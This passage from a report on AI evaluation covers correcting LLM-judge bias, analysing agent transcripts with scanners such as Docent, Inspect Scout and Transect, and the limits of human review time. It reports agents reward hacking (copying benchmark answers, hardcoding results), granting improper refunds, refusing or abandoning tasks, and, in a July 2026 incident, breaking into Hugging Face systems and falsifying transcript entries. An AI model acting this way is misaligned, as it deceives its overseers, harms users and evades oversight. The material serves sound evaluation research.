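These results are consistent with the factor-of-two limit, because the theorem doesn't cover a judge or panel that is more accurate than the tested model. Li also used half of each benchmark to learn the weights, or more than 900 labelled comparisons for RewardBench 2, whereas the company has 500 labels in total. Li measured the quality of individual probabilities, not the precision of an average. The company's judges may also all lack the same fact about deposits.

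### Deciding whether a model passes

A company may care less about the exact failure rate than about whether it is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this that keeps the chance of wrongly passing a model below a level the tester chooses, such as 5%.

Suppose the limit is 10%. A model that failed exactly that often would lead the judge to flag

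f + (c − f) × 0.10 = 0.065 + 0.685 × 0.10 = 13.4%

of its answers. The judge flagged only 12%, which seems good enough. But the company measured c and f on just 500 answers, so the test subtracts a safety margin:

margin = 1.645 × √(0.134 × 0.866 ÷ N + 0.10² × c(1 − c) ÷ 40 + 0.90² × f(1 − f) ÷ 460)

The three terms cover the uncertainty in the flagged share, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of error. The margin is 2.1 points, which lowers the threshold to 11.3%, so the assistant doesn't pass. If the company knew the judge's error rates exactly, the margin would be only 0.4 points and the assistant would pass with the same 12%. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap.

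PPI++ would be less strict here, since its one-sided 95% upper limit is about 9.6%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their test is less likely than versions of PPI to pass a model that deserves it. They accept this because their method shows which of the judge's error rates is the problem. In the example, the false-alarm rate contributes most of the margin, so the company should find a judge with fewer false alarms or label more answers to measure the rate more precisely. The researchers also work out when the judge is so poor that a test based on the human labels alone is more powerful.

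### Reusing labels from another model

Labels cost less per model if they are used for several models. A tester who needs only a ranking might not need labels at all. A judge with the same error rates for every model, like a rule-based scorer, ranks the models correctly if it does better than chance and scores enough answers.

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that a judge's scores alone can be enough to rank models when the scores are pass/fail, but not in general when they have three or more levels. With three levels, a judge may confuse low with middle or middle with high, and the same scores can fit different patterns of confusion that imply opposite rankings. They also tested how much the rankings on five benchmarks depended on assumptions about the judges' quality. The rankings held up well on some, including GPQA, but not on Omni-MATH, a set of hard maths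 problems.

Assuming that the judge's error rates stay constant is a strong assumption. Suppose the company releases a new version of its assistant that actually fails 6% of the time. The new version's writing style raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 6.5% to 9% but leaves the catch rate at 75%. The judge then flags about 13% of the answers. If the company corrects this figure with the old error rates, it gets 9.4% and wrongly concludes that the new version is worse than the old one, which fails 8% of the time.

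*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data when comparing two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro questions. In biology, Mistral Large as the judge had a Youden's J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. The estimates were much more reliable in maths, where the judges' error rates were more similar for the two models.

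The error from applying one model's rates to another grows as J falls, because the correction divides by J. In one of Fiedler's simulations, the judge's J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, and correcting both with the same rates gave a worse comparison than no correction. PPI++ stayed fairly accurate because it used labels for each model. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for every model before sharing labels between them, but this requires labels for each model, so sharing saves fewer of them.

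### When the labelled answers aren't typical

The same problem can arise within one model's answers. Suppose housing and health questions each make up half of the test, and the judge overstates the rate of bad answers by four percentage points on housing but is right on average on health. The overall bias is two points. If people label only housing answers, the company will subtract four points and report a rate two points too low. Labeling another thousand housing answers would narrow the margin of error but would not correct this bias.

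Labelling only the flagged answers saves time but has the same effect. The company would find the 30 false alarms in its sample but none of the ten misses, so its corrected rate would be 6%.

Unequal sampling does no harm if the company knows each answer's chance of being labelled, because it can give more weight to answers from groups where people labelled a smaller share, as in the example with 157 flagged and 343 unflagged answers. Weighting can't correct for a group with no labels, so the company has to label some of it or limit its claims to the topics people checked. Chen and colleagues leave to future work the problem of changes between the labelled answers and later use, such as a launch in a new country.

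### When the human labels are wrong

Every correction in this section assumes the human labels are correct. If 10% of answers are bad, and people catch only 80% of those and never flag a good answer, they will find a rate of 8%. All the corrected estimates would also settle at 8%. More labels from the same people wouldn't help, and neither would a judge that correctly flagged the answers they missed, because the correction would count those flags as false alarms.

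It can also be unclear whether a judge's preference is a mistake. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, published in 2026, tested a correction for answer length. The correction helped on LLMBar, where the people who labeled the answers didn't favor longer ones just for their length. On SummEval, a set of summaries, people tended to give longer ones higher scores, and correcting for length made it harder to identify the best summaries. Whether to correct for length on the deposit item would depend on whether tenants benefit from the longer answers or are merely impressed by them.

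Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to people as well. If the company hires non-experts whose verdicts are less accurate than the assistant's advice, even an unlimited number of their labels could at most double the value of a small sample from housing lawyers.

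## Reading the records of long agent runs

A housing lawyer can read a 300-word answer and label it good or bad. An agent that files a tenant's deposit claim takes longer to check, because it may read the lease, look up the rules, fill in forms and correct its mistakes over perhaps 200 steps. The program that checks the finished claim reports only a pass or a fail, so anyone who wants to know how the agent produced the claim has to read the transcript.

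### What the record contains

The transcript of an agent's run records the task, any standing instructions, the tools the agent had, and limits such as a maximum number of steps. Each step then adds the model's text, its tool call, and the result or error message. Kirgis and colleagues also want the log to include the scorer's input, criteria and decision, because the fault may lie in the scoring.

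Reconstructing what the agent saw can take some work, because the benchmark supplies the task, the scaffold adds tools and more instructions, and the model's provider may add its own instructions. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages showed the agent a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers noticed only later that this revealed that it was a test, according to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026).

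Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence. For example, if the deposit agent's log records that it opened the landlord's file but not whether it had permission to, a reader can't tell from the log whether it broke a rule.

### What a pass or a fail leaves out

The deposit agent could pass because it found the expected record in a folder that the test software had left open, or fail because the simulated website crashed. It could also email the tenant's bank details to a stranger and then file a correct claim, and the program would record a pass.

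Kirgis and colleagues found documented cases of all three problems. Some agents doing software repairs in SWE-bench looked up the real fix in the project's history. Web-research agents found a public dataset that one of them recognised as "a benchmark for testing AI systems", and copied the answers. Scores can also be too low. The research group Transluce raised an agent's performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing software packages that the standard set-up lacked. Some customer-service agents refunded or charged customers more than twice the correct amount.

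Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets its score by subverting the measurement instead of doing the task. Honest work and a hack can produce the same score, so *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) argues that reviewers can tell them apart only by reading the full record of the run.

Kirgis and colleagues argue against counting a shortcut that works as a success, because a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. An agent that passes by finding the answer file has shown some skill, but it won't have such a file when it handles tenants' real claims. Better-designed tests would close some of these loopholes, but designers can't foresee every shortcut, and more capable agents will probably find more of them.

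### Seven steps from a question to a finding

A tester with 1,000 long transcripts can't read them all, and a model told to "find anything odd" will return loosely related remarks. Dubois and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart, METR and several other organisations set out a seven-step procedure. They illustrate it by examining unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text.

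The first step is to state the purpose, which here was to check whether anything had invalidated the results. The second is to organize the logs, which the team did by dropping incomplete runs and building a database of 1,247 transcripts from four models.

The third step is for a person to read the run records. The guide warns that people are often tempted to rush or skip this step. It suggests sampling passed and failed runs, runs that hit a token limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. It is also worth checking when a model solves hard tasks but fails easy ones. In the low-scoring Cybench runs, the researchers found agents that refused a step as too dangerous or stopped halfway through.

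To see how common this was, they searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, including some clear ones, because models refuse in many ways and newer models use different phrases from older ones. A word such as "dangerous" can also appear in an agent's ordinary remarks about insecure software.

The fourth step narrows the question to something a scanner can detect. "Why did the agent fail?" became "Did it refuse?", with a list of signs to look for. In the fifth step, the team wrote a scanner, a prompt that has a language model read each transcript and put it in one of four categories:

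- The agent earnestly tries to solve the task.
- It refuses at some point but still makes meaningful progress.
- It avoids the task without openly refusing.
- It refuses persistently and never attempts the task.

The scanner read whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. When the researchers tried it on ten transcripts and then on ten more, the scanning model sometimes began solving the hacking exercise instead of classifying the run, so they rewrote the prompt to make its task clearer. They also recommend that a scanner cite the messages it relies on, since models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

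The sixth step is to check the scanner against human labels. A researcher labelled 400 samples, and the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals and an accuracy of 99.0% across all four categories. The guide names GPT-5 as the scanning model but gives these scores for Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model produced them. Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise. The labelling showed that the definitions missed some agents that gave up after claiming an exercise was unsolvable. The team added this behaviour to the third category and tested the new version against the same labels, so the result doesn't show how well the scanner works on transcripts it wasn't adjusted to fit.

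In the seventh step, testers use the results, for instance to rerun the refused tasks or test whether refusals predict failure. Each result is still linked to particular messages, so a reader can trace a count of refusals back to the sentences in which agents refused.

Testers also have to decide which of the scanner's mistakes they can tolerate. If the company wants to know whether the deposit agent ever deletes a tenant's files, the scanner should be set to miss as little as possible. Deletions should be rare, so people can check every flag and discard the false alarms. If the company instead wants to know how often the agent misreads a lease, false alarms and misses both distort the answer. The corrections for a judge's bias apply here too, and people have to label some of the runs the scanner didn't flag.

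Kirgis and colleagues add a simple check, counting the flagged behaviour separately in passed and failed runs. If nearly all attempts at cheating are in failed runs, they are worrying but haven't inflated the score.

### Docent, Inspect Scout and Transect

Testers can write all of this software themselves, but several free or shared tools now provide much of it. These include Docent, from Transluce, and Inspect Scout, from Meridian Labs. The AI Security Institute built Transect on top of Inspect Scout with help from Meridian, and Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Transect*.

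| Tool | What the analyst supplies | What the analyst gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Docent | A description of a behaviour, which the analyst can refine while exploring | Matching runs and passages from thousands of transcripts |
| Inspect Scout | A scanner, which may be a keyword search, a rule or a prompt for a model | A table of results with links to the messages, and a comparison with human labels |
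| Transect | A reusable file with the task's background and category definitions, and a choice of judges | A timeline of a run with labels, events and token use, and tables for comparing runs |

Docent suits an analyst who doesn't yet know what to look for. Inspect Scout gives more control over each scanner, but the analyst has to assemble the separate results into an account of the run. Transect assembles that account itself, and its definitions can be reused on other runs of the same kind of test. The paper on Transect, written by the tool's developers, compares what the tools do but doesn't test which finds more of what is in a transcript.

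### Half the tasks in τ-bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues used Docent to examine the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test, using results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They first looked for tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks on which stronger models did relatively worse than weaker ones, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. They then used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify failed runs as the fault of the agent or the benchmark, based on the run, the airline's policy and the answer key. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand.

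Twenty-five of the 50 airline tasks had errors. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, which could lead the simulated customer to confuse the direction of a flight. The other eight had database or grading faults, such as a reservation whose date didn't match the flight's.

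The models' average chance of passing a task five times out of five was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. The original figure was therefore 48% below the corrected one, which is why the researchers claim that the benchmark had understated the agents' ability by nearly half. The flawed tasks make up the other half of the benchmark, so the average on them must have been about 1.6% (2 × 20.8 − 40.0). Removing them raised the overall average only because hardly any agent could pass them reliably.

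The corrected figure may still be too high. The search concentrated on failures, so it was unlikely to find tasks that agents pass for the wrong reason. An agent that returned only empty replies had passed 38% of the original 50 tasks.

The study also measured how well the models could have done the job alone. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that people found faulty. Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of those 25. The models missed few faulty tasks, but a tester who trusted GPT-5 would have discarded 12 sound ones. Requiring both models to agree would have helped only a little, since at least six of the 29 tasks that both flagged were sound according to the researchers. People also disagreed with each other, as a team at Amazon that had checked the same benchmark independently reached different verdicts from the researchers on nine of the 50 tasks.

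A second scan checked how often agents gave in to pressure from customers, which the pass rate doesn't measure. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's rules, and a judge looked for runs in which the agent granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass rate, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. An airline choosing between them would want to know this because real customers push more often than simulated ones.

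### What the Leaderboard's scans found

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues used Docent on 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks: AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing published results). The transcripts came from 36 combinations of model and scaffold.

Many of the failures had different causes but received the same score of zero. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had encountered at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. In AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the final answer broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of failures. Some of those instructions conflicted. AssistantBench instructed agents to return nothing if they couldn't find an answer, while the scaffold instructed them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents therefore submitted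 their explanation for abstaining, which the scorer counted as a wrong answer.

The scans also revealed successes that agents hadn't earned. In eight AssistantBench runs, the agent found the official answer online, and in the programming tests some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the checks. Other agents did harm, for example by booking a flight with the wrong credit card.

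Agents that checked their work, for instance by writing a test for their own code, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Those that recovered from an error were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. These correlations don't establish that telling agents to check more would help, because an agent may find it easier to check and correct its work on easy tasks, which it would have passed anyway. Kapoor and colleagues validated the scans by reading a sample of flagged transcripts, which can't show what the scanners missed.

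The most expensive discovery concerned a fourth benchmark, τ-bench. Its official code included a scaffold that gives the agent a few worked examples, and the team found from the logs that these examples came from the test itself. The team had already paid for the runs and had to discard that scaffold's results.

### How to count a run in which the model cheated

Eight copied answers hardly change an average over hundreds of runs, but when many runs involve cheating, the way they are counted can decide the result. METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

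The pass rate depends on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose that in 100 runs a model passes 50 honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30. The pass rate is 50% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 62.5% (50 out of 80) if the tester drops those runs, and 70% if the tester counts them as passes. The differences can be much larger for a time horizon, the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%. When the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in the rate moves that crossing point a long way.

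Counting runs with cheating as failures assumes that the model couldn't do the task, although it may have cheated because that was quicker. Dropping those runs assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes measures the ability to get a pass by any means, which matters to someone worried about what the model could do but is weak evidence of whether it can do the work. A reader who sees only one of METR's three figures can't tell that counting these runs differently would have changed it by a factor of more than 20.

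All three calculations need a list of the runs that involved cheating, so an unreliable scanner would make even a carefully chosen method unreliable.

### A single run of 13 million tokens

Pilditch and colleagues used Transect on a run for which nobody had a simple definition of success, whereas cheating is fairly well defined. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to research how to detect when changes in incoming data are harming a machine learning model's accuracy, without seeing the right answers, and produce a finished paper. The brief came from an unpublished paper by human researchers, so the two papers could be compared.

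The run produced about 13 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours to read them. The main agent started 79 sub-agents, which generated 89% of the tokens. A human operator sent 57 messages, mostly to sort out permissions and other practical problems.

Transect put the run on a timeline. Some of its scanners extract recorded facts, such as when the operator sent a message. Others use a language model to label what the agent was doing. For this run, the model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs with a single research activity, such as debugging, writing up or forming a hypothesis.

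Only two outputs were labeled as hypotheses, while 56 were labeled as reflecting. Token use was similarly uneven. In a breakdown that puts the total at 14.5 million tokens, the agent used 7.8 million to review its own work, 2.9 million to write the manuscript, and about 22,000 to come up with solutions. Of the 46 works cited in the agent's paper, 18 had no match in three large publication registries, compared with four of 69 for the human paper. A missing entry doesn't prove that a reference is invented, but someone would have to check it.

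The agent appears to have spent its effort on polishing a paper and hardly any on ideas. Pilditch and colleagues treat the missing label as weak evidence of this, because each output could have only one label, and an idea that came up while the agent was debugging would count as debugging. The operator's early messages suggest that the set-up may instead have kept the agent busy with permissions when it could have been doing research. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to change the set-up and run the agent again.

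### The analyst's freedom to choose

Another team could reasonably have allowed two labels per output, used a different model as the judge, labelled whole phases of the run or counted tokens instead of outputs. Three reasonable options for each of four decisions give 81 ways to analyse the same transcript. An analyst who tries several may unintentionally settle on one that gives a striking result, a problem statisticians call the garden of forking paths.

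Transect has the analyst write down the categories and their definitions in advance and reuse them for every run in the same family of tests. It also stores the prompts and the judge's responses so other researchers can re-examine them. Analysts can rename the categories without changing the definitions to check how much a result depends on the names. The analyst still chooses the categories and definitions, but others can see those choices, and the analyst can't quietly redefine "hypothesis" after seeing the results.

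Another check is to repeat the labelling, which measures how consistent the labels are but not whether they are correct. The judge labelled each output five times, and all five labels agreed for 81.7% of outputs. The judge and the agent were both Claude Opus 4.7, and judges can be biased towards related models. Pilditch and colleagues call for labels from human experts to settle whether the categories are correct, but this demonstration had none.

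### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

The largest published attempt to read agents' records concerned an attack in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they read the records.

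The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, many of them several million tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, though they could ask for more data. The first visit, which was meant to be the only one, gave them about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received the much broader set on the third visit, after objecting that their data was incomplete. OpenAI didn't pay for the inquiry, but it could remove non-public information from the report.

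The three investigators couldn't read all the records in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and pick out passages for them to read themselves. One copy of the model often directed many others. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free use and eventually let them process 400 million tokens a minute, 2,000 times the limit in the invented company's test.

METR reports several problems with this approach. One of the model's analyses left out a large amount of data for an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. Its reports ran to more than 1,000 pages and often buried the main findings, so checking them was slow and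 the investigators had to accept much of their content without checking it.

A more awkward problem was that the investigators were relying on GPT-5.6 Sol to report on an attack in which other copies of it had taken part. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. They still judged that they couldn't have completed an inquiry of this scope in the time available without it.

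The records were also open to doubt. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. A more ambitious forgery might leave no trace, but the investigators thought that if agents had managed one, some intermediate attempts would have shown up. To check the transcripts for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main channel.

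### Whether scanners bring back the judge's problems

Some critics think that using a model to read the transcripts only moves the difficulty, because someone then has to check that model. Reading million-token transcripts several times also costs money that could pay for more runs.

Kirgis and colleagues accept that scanners are imperfect but argue that looking for one named behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is a poor agent can still be a good reader. They also argue that extra money is better spent on reading a few logs closely than on producing another batch of scores, because the reading reveals more.

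*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) compared several scanners with human grades. In almost all cases, the scanners were more likely to flag transcripts that people considered seriously flawed. But their quality varied widely with the model and the type of flaw, so a good result for one scanner is weak evidence that another will work well. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was no better than chance at recognising tool failures.

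*BenchShield* (2026) reports a much worse result for reward hacking. A model read 40 transcripts, along with each run's task and outcome, and classified each run as hacked or honest. It was right 36.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. Forty transcripts is a small sample, but error rates this high would make any count of hacked runs useless.

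Two scanners can agree and both be wrong. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled some of the hardest runs, including many on which the models had disagreed. Each model matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases, and where the two models agreed, they matched it in 18 of 23. The models' overall accuracy was probably higher, since these cases were chosen for their difficulty, but a tester who sent only the disagreements to a person would have missed the five errors that both models made.

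The reply by Kirgis and colleagues is strongest when the question is narrow, the scanner misses little, and people check what it flags. Their own study met these conditions, and the models' false alarms added some reading time but didn't affect the result. The reply is weaker for open-ended inquiries like the one at OpenAI, where the model had to pick out what was important across 1,300 transcripts and no fixed text contained the answer.

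Giving scanners more evidence may be part of the remedy. *BenchShield* attributes its poor result to evidence missing from the transcript. A transcript records what the agent tried, but the scorer's code determines whether the trick could have worked, and the test's configuration shows whether the opportunity existed. A scanner looking for cheating by the deposit agent would therefore need the program that checks the claims and a list of the files the agent could open.

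## How human time limits the whole process

At the provider's limit, collecting the 20,000 answers in the invented test takes 2.5 hours. If a person needs three minutes to read each answer and judge whether it is sound, reviewing them all takes 1,000 hours. Collecting the answers ten times faster would save 2.25 of the total 1,002.5 hours, or about 0.2%.

The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. If one stage takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, then

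overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Generating replies takes up 0.25% of the total time (p), so doing it ten times faster makes the whole test 1.002 times as fast. Even instant replies would save only 2.5 hours, while cutting reading time to 90 seconds per answer would save 500 hours.

Hiring more readers would get the answers read sooner, but the total reading time would stay the same. Ten people who each read for six hours a day would finish in about 17 working days, and the company would still pay for 1,000 hours. The law also assumes that the amount of work stays the same. If the company used faster queries to send 200,000 prompts, reading all the answers would take 10,000 hours.

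### Reading only the flagged answers

The company can reduce the reading by having a judge go through all the answers first. The 20,000 answers contain 20 serious errors. If the judge catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other 19,980 answers, it flags about 216 answers, 16 of them with serious errors. People can read the flagged answers in about 11 hours, or about 40 minutes for each serious error they find.

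The other four errors are among the 19,784 answers that the judge passed. If people read 500 of these at random, which takes 25 hours, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 500 ÷ 19,784)⁴ ≈ 10%

For a 95% chance, the readers would need to check about 10,400 answers, which would take more than 500 hours. If they find no serious errors in their 500 answers, up to about 120 could still remain among the answers the judge passed, by the rule of three.

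The company could instead use a more suspicious judge or add a second one. The table shows the average number of serious errors that people would find with each option.

| What people read | Answers | Hours | Serious errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 500 answers at random | 500 | 25 | 0.5 |
| The judge's flags | 216 | 11 | 16 |
| The flags and 500 random passed answers | 716 | 36 | 16.1 |
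| Flags from a judge that catches 95% and wrongly flags 5% | 1,018 | 51 | 19 |
| Flags from either of two judges like the first, with independent mistakes | 417 | 21 | 19.2 |

The stricter judge adds 40 hours of reading and finds three more errors, or about 13 hours per error. Finding one error by reading passed answers at random would take about 250 hours. Adding a second judge could work even better, unless it has the same gaps in knowledge as the first. In that case, it may catch none of the four missed errors and still add 200 false alarms.

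Machine speed matters more when people read only the answers that an automated judge flags, plus 500 others. If the judge and the other machine stage each take 2.5 hours, the whole process takes about 41 hours, and making both stages ten times faster would save 11% of that time.

### Choosing what else to read

Reading answers at random finds few rare errors, but it doesn't require anyone to guess where the errors are. An answer that the judge misjudges with high confidence is as likely to be read by a person as any other.

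Choosing answers by category can find more errors if the company already suspects a weak spot. Suppose 1,000 of the passed answers are about eviction and contain three of the four missed errors. Reading 500 of those answers would find at least one error about 88% of the time. But people who read only eviction answers would miss the fourth error if it was in an answer about medicine.

Choosing items by category saves much less when the goal is to estimate an average rate. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculated how many human ratings could be saved by having people rate more items in categories where a judge is unreliable. The saving was up to 12.9% when the judge's scores explained 80% of the variation in human ratings in one category and 10% in another, but barely 2% when they explained 60% and 30%.

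People can also read the answers the judge is least certain about. This works only if the judge is less certain when it is wrong. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested this with judges that chose the better of two answers. When one correct and one incorrect verdict were compared at random, GPT-4-turbo's confidence score was higher for the correct one 64% of the time. Mistral-7B's was higher only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

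The researchers got better results by having the judge imitate several people. They showed it five examples of one person's choices, asked it to judge a new pair, and repeated this for five people. They counted the judge's answer as confident only if the five simulated people agreed. This raised the figures to 72% for GPT-4-turbo and 63% for Mistral-7B. These are old models, but a company can run the same check on any judge if it has some human labels.

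Disagreement between judges can also point readers to difficult answers. It can't reveal shared mistakes, such as the five that both models made in the *BAITBENCH* sample. Pilditch and colleagues allow for this in Transect, where a second model can recheck labels with low confidence or agreement, along with a random selection of the rest.

### Errors that are easy to correct

A reader who finds an error may not be able to correct it quickly. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, therefore rank answers by

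priority = risk of error × ease of correction × impact ÷ cost of review

The researchers tried this on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. They had deliberately made half the answers wrong, for instance by changing a number or exaggerating how widely a finding applied. The budget allowed for reviewing 144 answers, or 20%.

Reviewers could read only 144 answers, and 360 were wrong, so even a perfect ranking would have left 60% of the wrong answers unread. Random reading left 80% unread, ranking by risk alone left 60.5%, and the new ranking reached the 60% minimum. The new ranking also gave reviewers about 102 wrong answers with a clear correction, compared with 43 for ranking by risk alone.

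However, the new ranking selected nearly all the altered numbers for review but none of the exaggerated findings, and the errors it left out were more serious on the whole. For the deposit item, it might send reviewers an answer with a wrong deadline but leave out one that applied another country's law. A company looking for dangerous advice should probably give impact much more weight than ease of correction. No human reviewers took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show how much time the ranking would save them.

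### Escalation with a guarantee

In an escalation scheme, the tester accepts a judge's verdict if the judge's confidence is above a threshold and sends the other cases to a stronger judge or a person. The threshold is hard to choose. Jung and colleagues set it using 500 comparisons that people have already labelled. They start with the strictest threshold and lower it in steps. At each step, they calculate an upper limit on how often the accepted verdicts would disagree with people, and stop before this limit exceeds the rate the tester allows.

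In one experiment, AI judges had to agree with people 90% of the time on which of two summaries was better. A cheap judge went first, and the cases it was unsure about went to two stronger ones. Together the judges accepted 55.7% of cases, and their verdicts on those cases met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 repeated trials, just above the 90% that the method guarantees. Simply trusting GPT-4 whenever it reported at least 90% confidence covered 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of trials.

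The remaining 44.3% of cases had no accepted verdict. If the judges left the same share of the invented test undecided, people would have to read 8,860 answers, which would take 443 hours.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a web search between the judge's first attempt and the handover to a person. The judge first uses its own knowledge to assess whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its confidence is too low, it tries again with three search results. If its confidence is still too low, it gives no verdict.

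The search helped a lot when the tester allowed 20% of accepted verdicts to be wrong. On one set of questions, an eight-billion-parameter judge accepted 7% of cases without the search and 82% with it. But when the tester allowed only 5% to be wrong, the judges accepted between 0% and 21% of cases, depending on the judge, the questions and the model that answered them. Even at 21%, people would still have to read 15,800 of the company's 20,000 answers. The judges were small open models, and stronger ones might accept more.

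The error rate among accepted verdicts stayed within the limit in every set-up, even when the researchers repeated the searches three months later and got many different pages. The formal guarantee applies to thresholds fixed in advance, but the main version of the method searches many combinations of thresholds for the best pair. The researchers offer a stricter version that corrects for this. They didn't test the human review, and in the main experiments a language model supplied the "true" labels by comparing answers with a reference.

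Both guarantees apply to the average accepted verdict, so they offer little protection against rare errors. When serious errors are rare, a judge that passed every answer without checking for them would easily meet a 5% limit and send nothing to a person.

### How long experts take

Judging a complicated case can take much longer than three minutes. Singh and colleagues report that a reviewer of customer-service calls completed 10 to 15 cases in a six-hour day, or one every 24 to 36 minutes. For each case, the reviewer compared the voice conversation with a text version and an ideal one. The reviewer also marked speech-recognition errors and counted how many turns the agent needed to recover from them and how often the customer had to repeat something. At that pace, having three reviewers judge each of the 242 conversations would take roughly 290 to 440 hours, and reviewing 20,000 conversations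 once each would take 8,000 to 12,000 hours.

Long written answers can take even longer to mark. In Arnal and colleagues' study of business decisions, answers averaged about 7,500 words, and one expert needed around five hours to mark the six answers to a question, or about 50 minutes per answer. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, the 4,000 hours of marking would cost $400,000, ten times as much as the 21,730 runs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

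Writing the questions also took work. A model tried each question first, and writers had to revise any it answered too well, which took about 30 attempts on average. This work comes before the test and doesn't grow with the number of models tested, whereas marking does.

When Arnal and colleagues drew smaller samples from their results, about 100 of the 413 questions were typically enough to separate each model from the next at the 1% significance level. Using only 100 questions would have cut the marking to about 1,000 hours. But they could calculate this only once they had the results, and closely matched models would need more questions.

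### Human baselines and studies that can't be hurried

Testers also need people's time to establish a human baseline, which is a measure of how well people do the same task. Arnal and colleagues collected expert answers to 33 of their questions and had two other experts mark each answer without knowing who had written it. The experts' answers met the study's standard 92.4% of the time, while the best model met it on 56.9% of the full set of questions. The comparison favours the experts somewhat, because they had also written the questions and the marking checklists. Other experts would make a fairer baseline, but they would first have to work through problems they had never seen.

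A human baseline for long agent tasks can take far more time. If a task takes a skilled person 16 hours, three attempts by different people take 48 hours of skilled work. Even if the three people work at the same time, the baseline still takes about 16 hours.

Studies of how much an AI system helps its users have the same problem. A biology trial with 153 participants ran in a laboratory from June to August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, when the models it tested were more than half a year old. More participants would have made the results more precise, but each person would still have needed time to do the laboratory work. Sending queries faster would barely have shortened the delay.

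### Days instead of weeks

Outside testers often have to fit their work into the short period before a company releases a model. Some testers told Axios that this period had shrunk from weeks to days, but they didn't say how long particular tests lasted, so it is unclear how common such short periods are.

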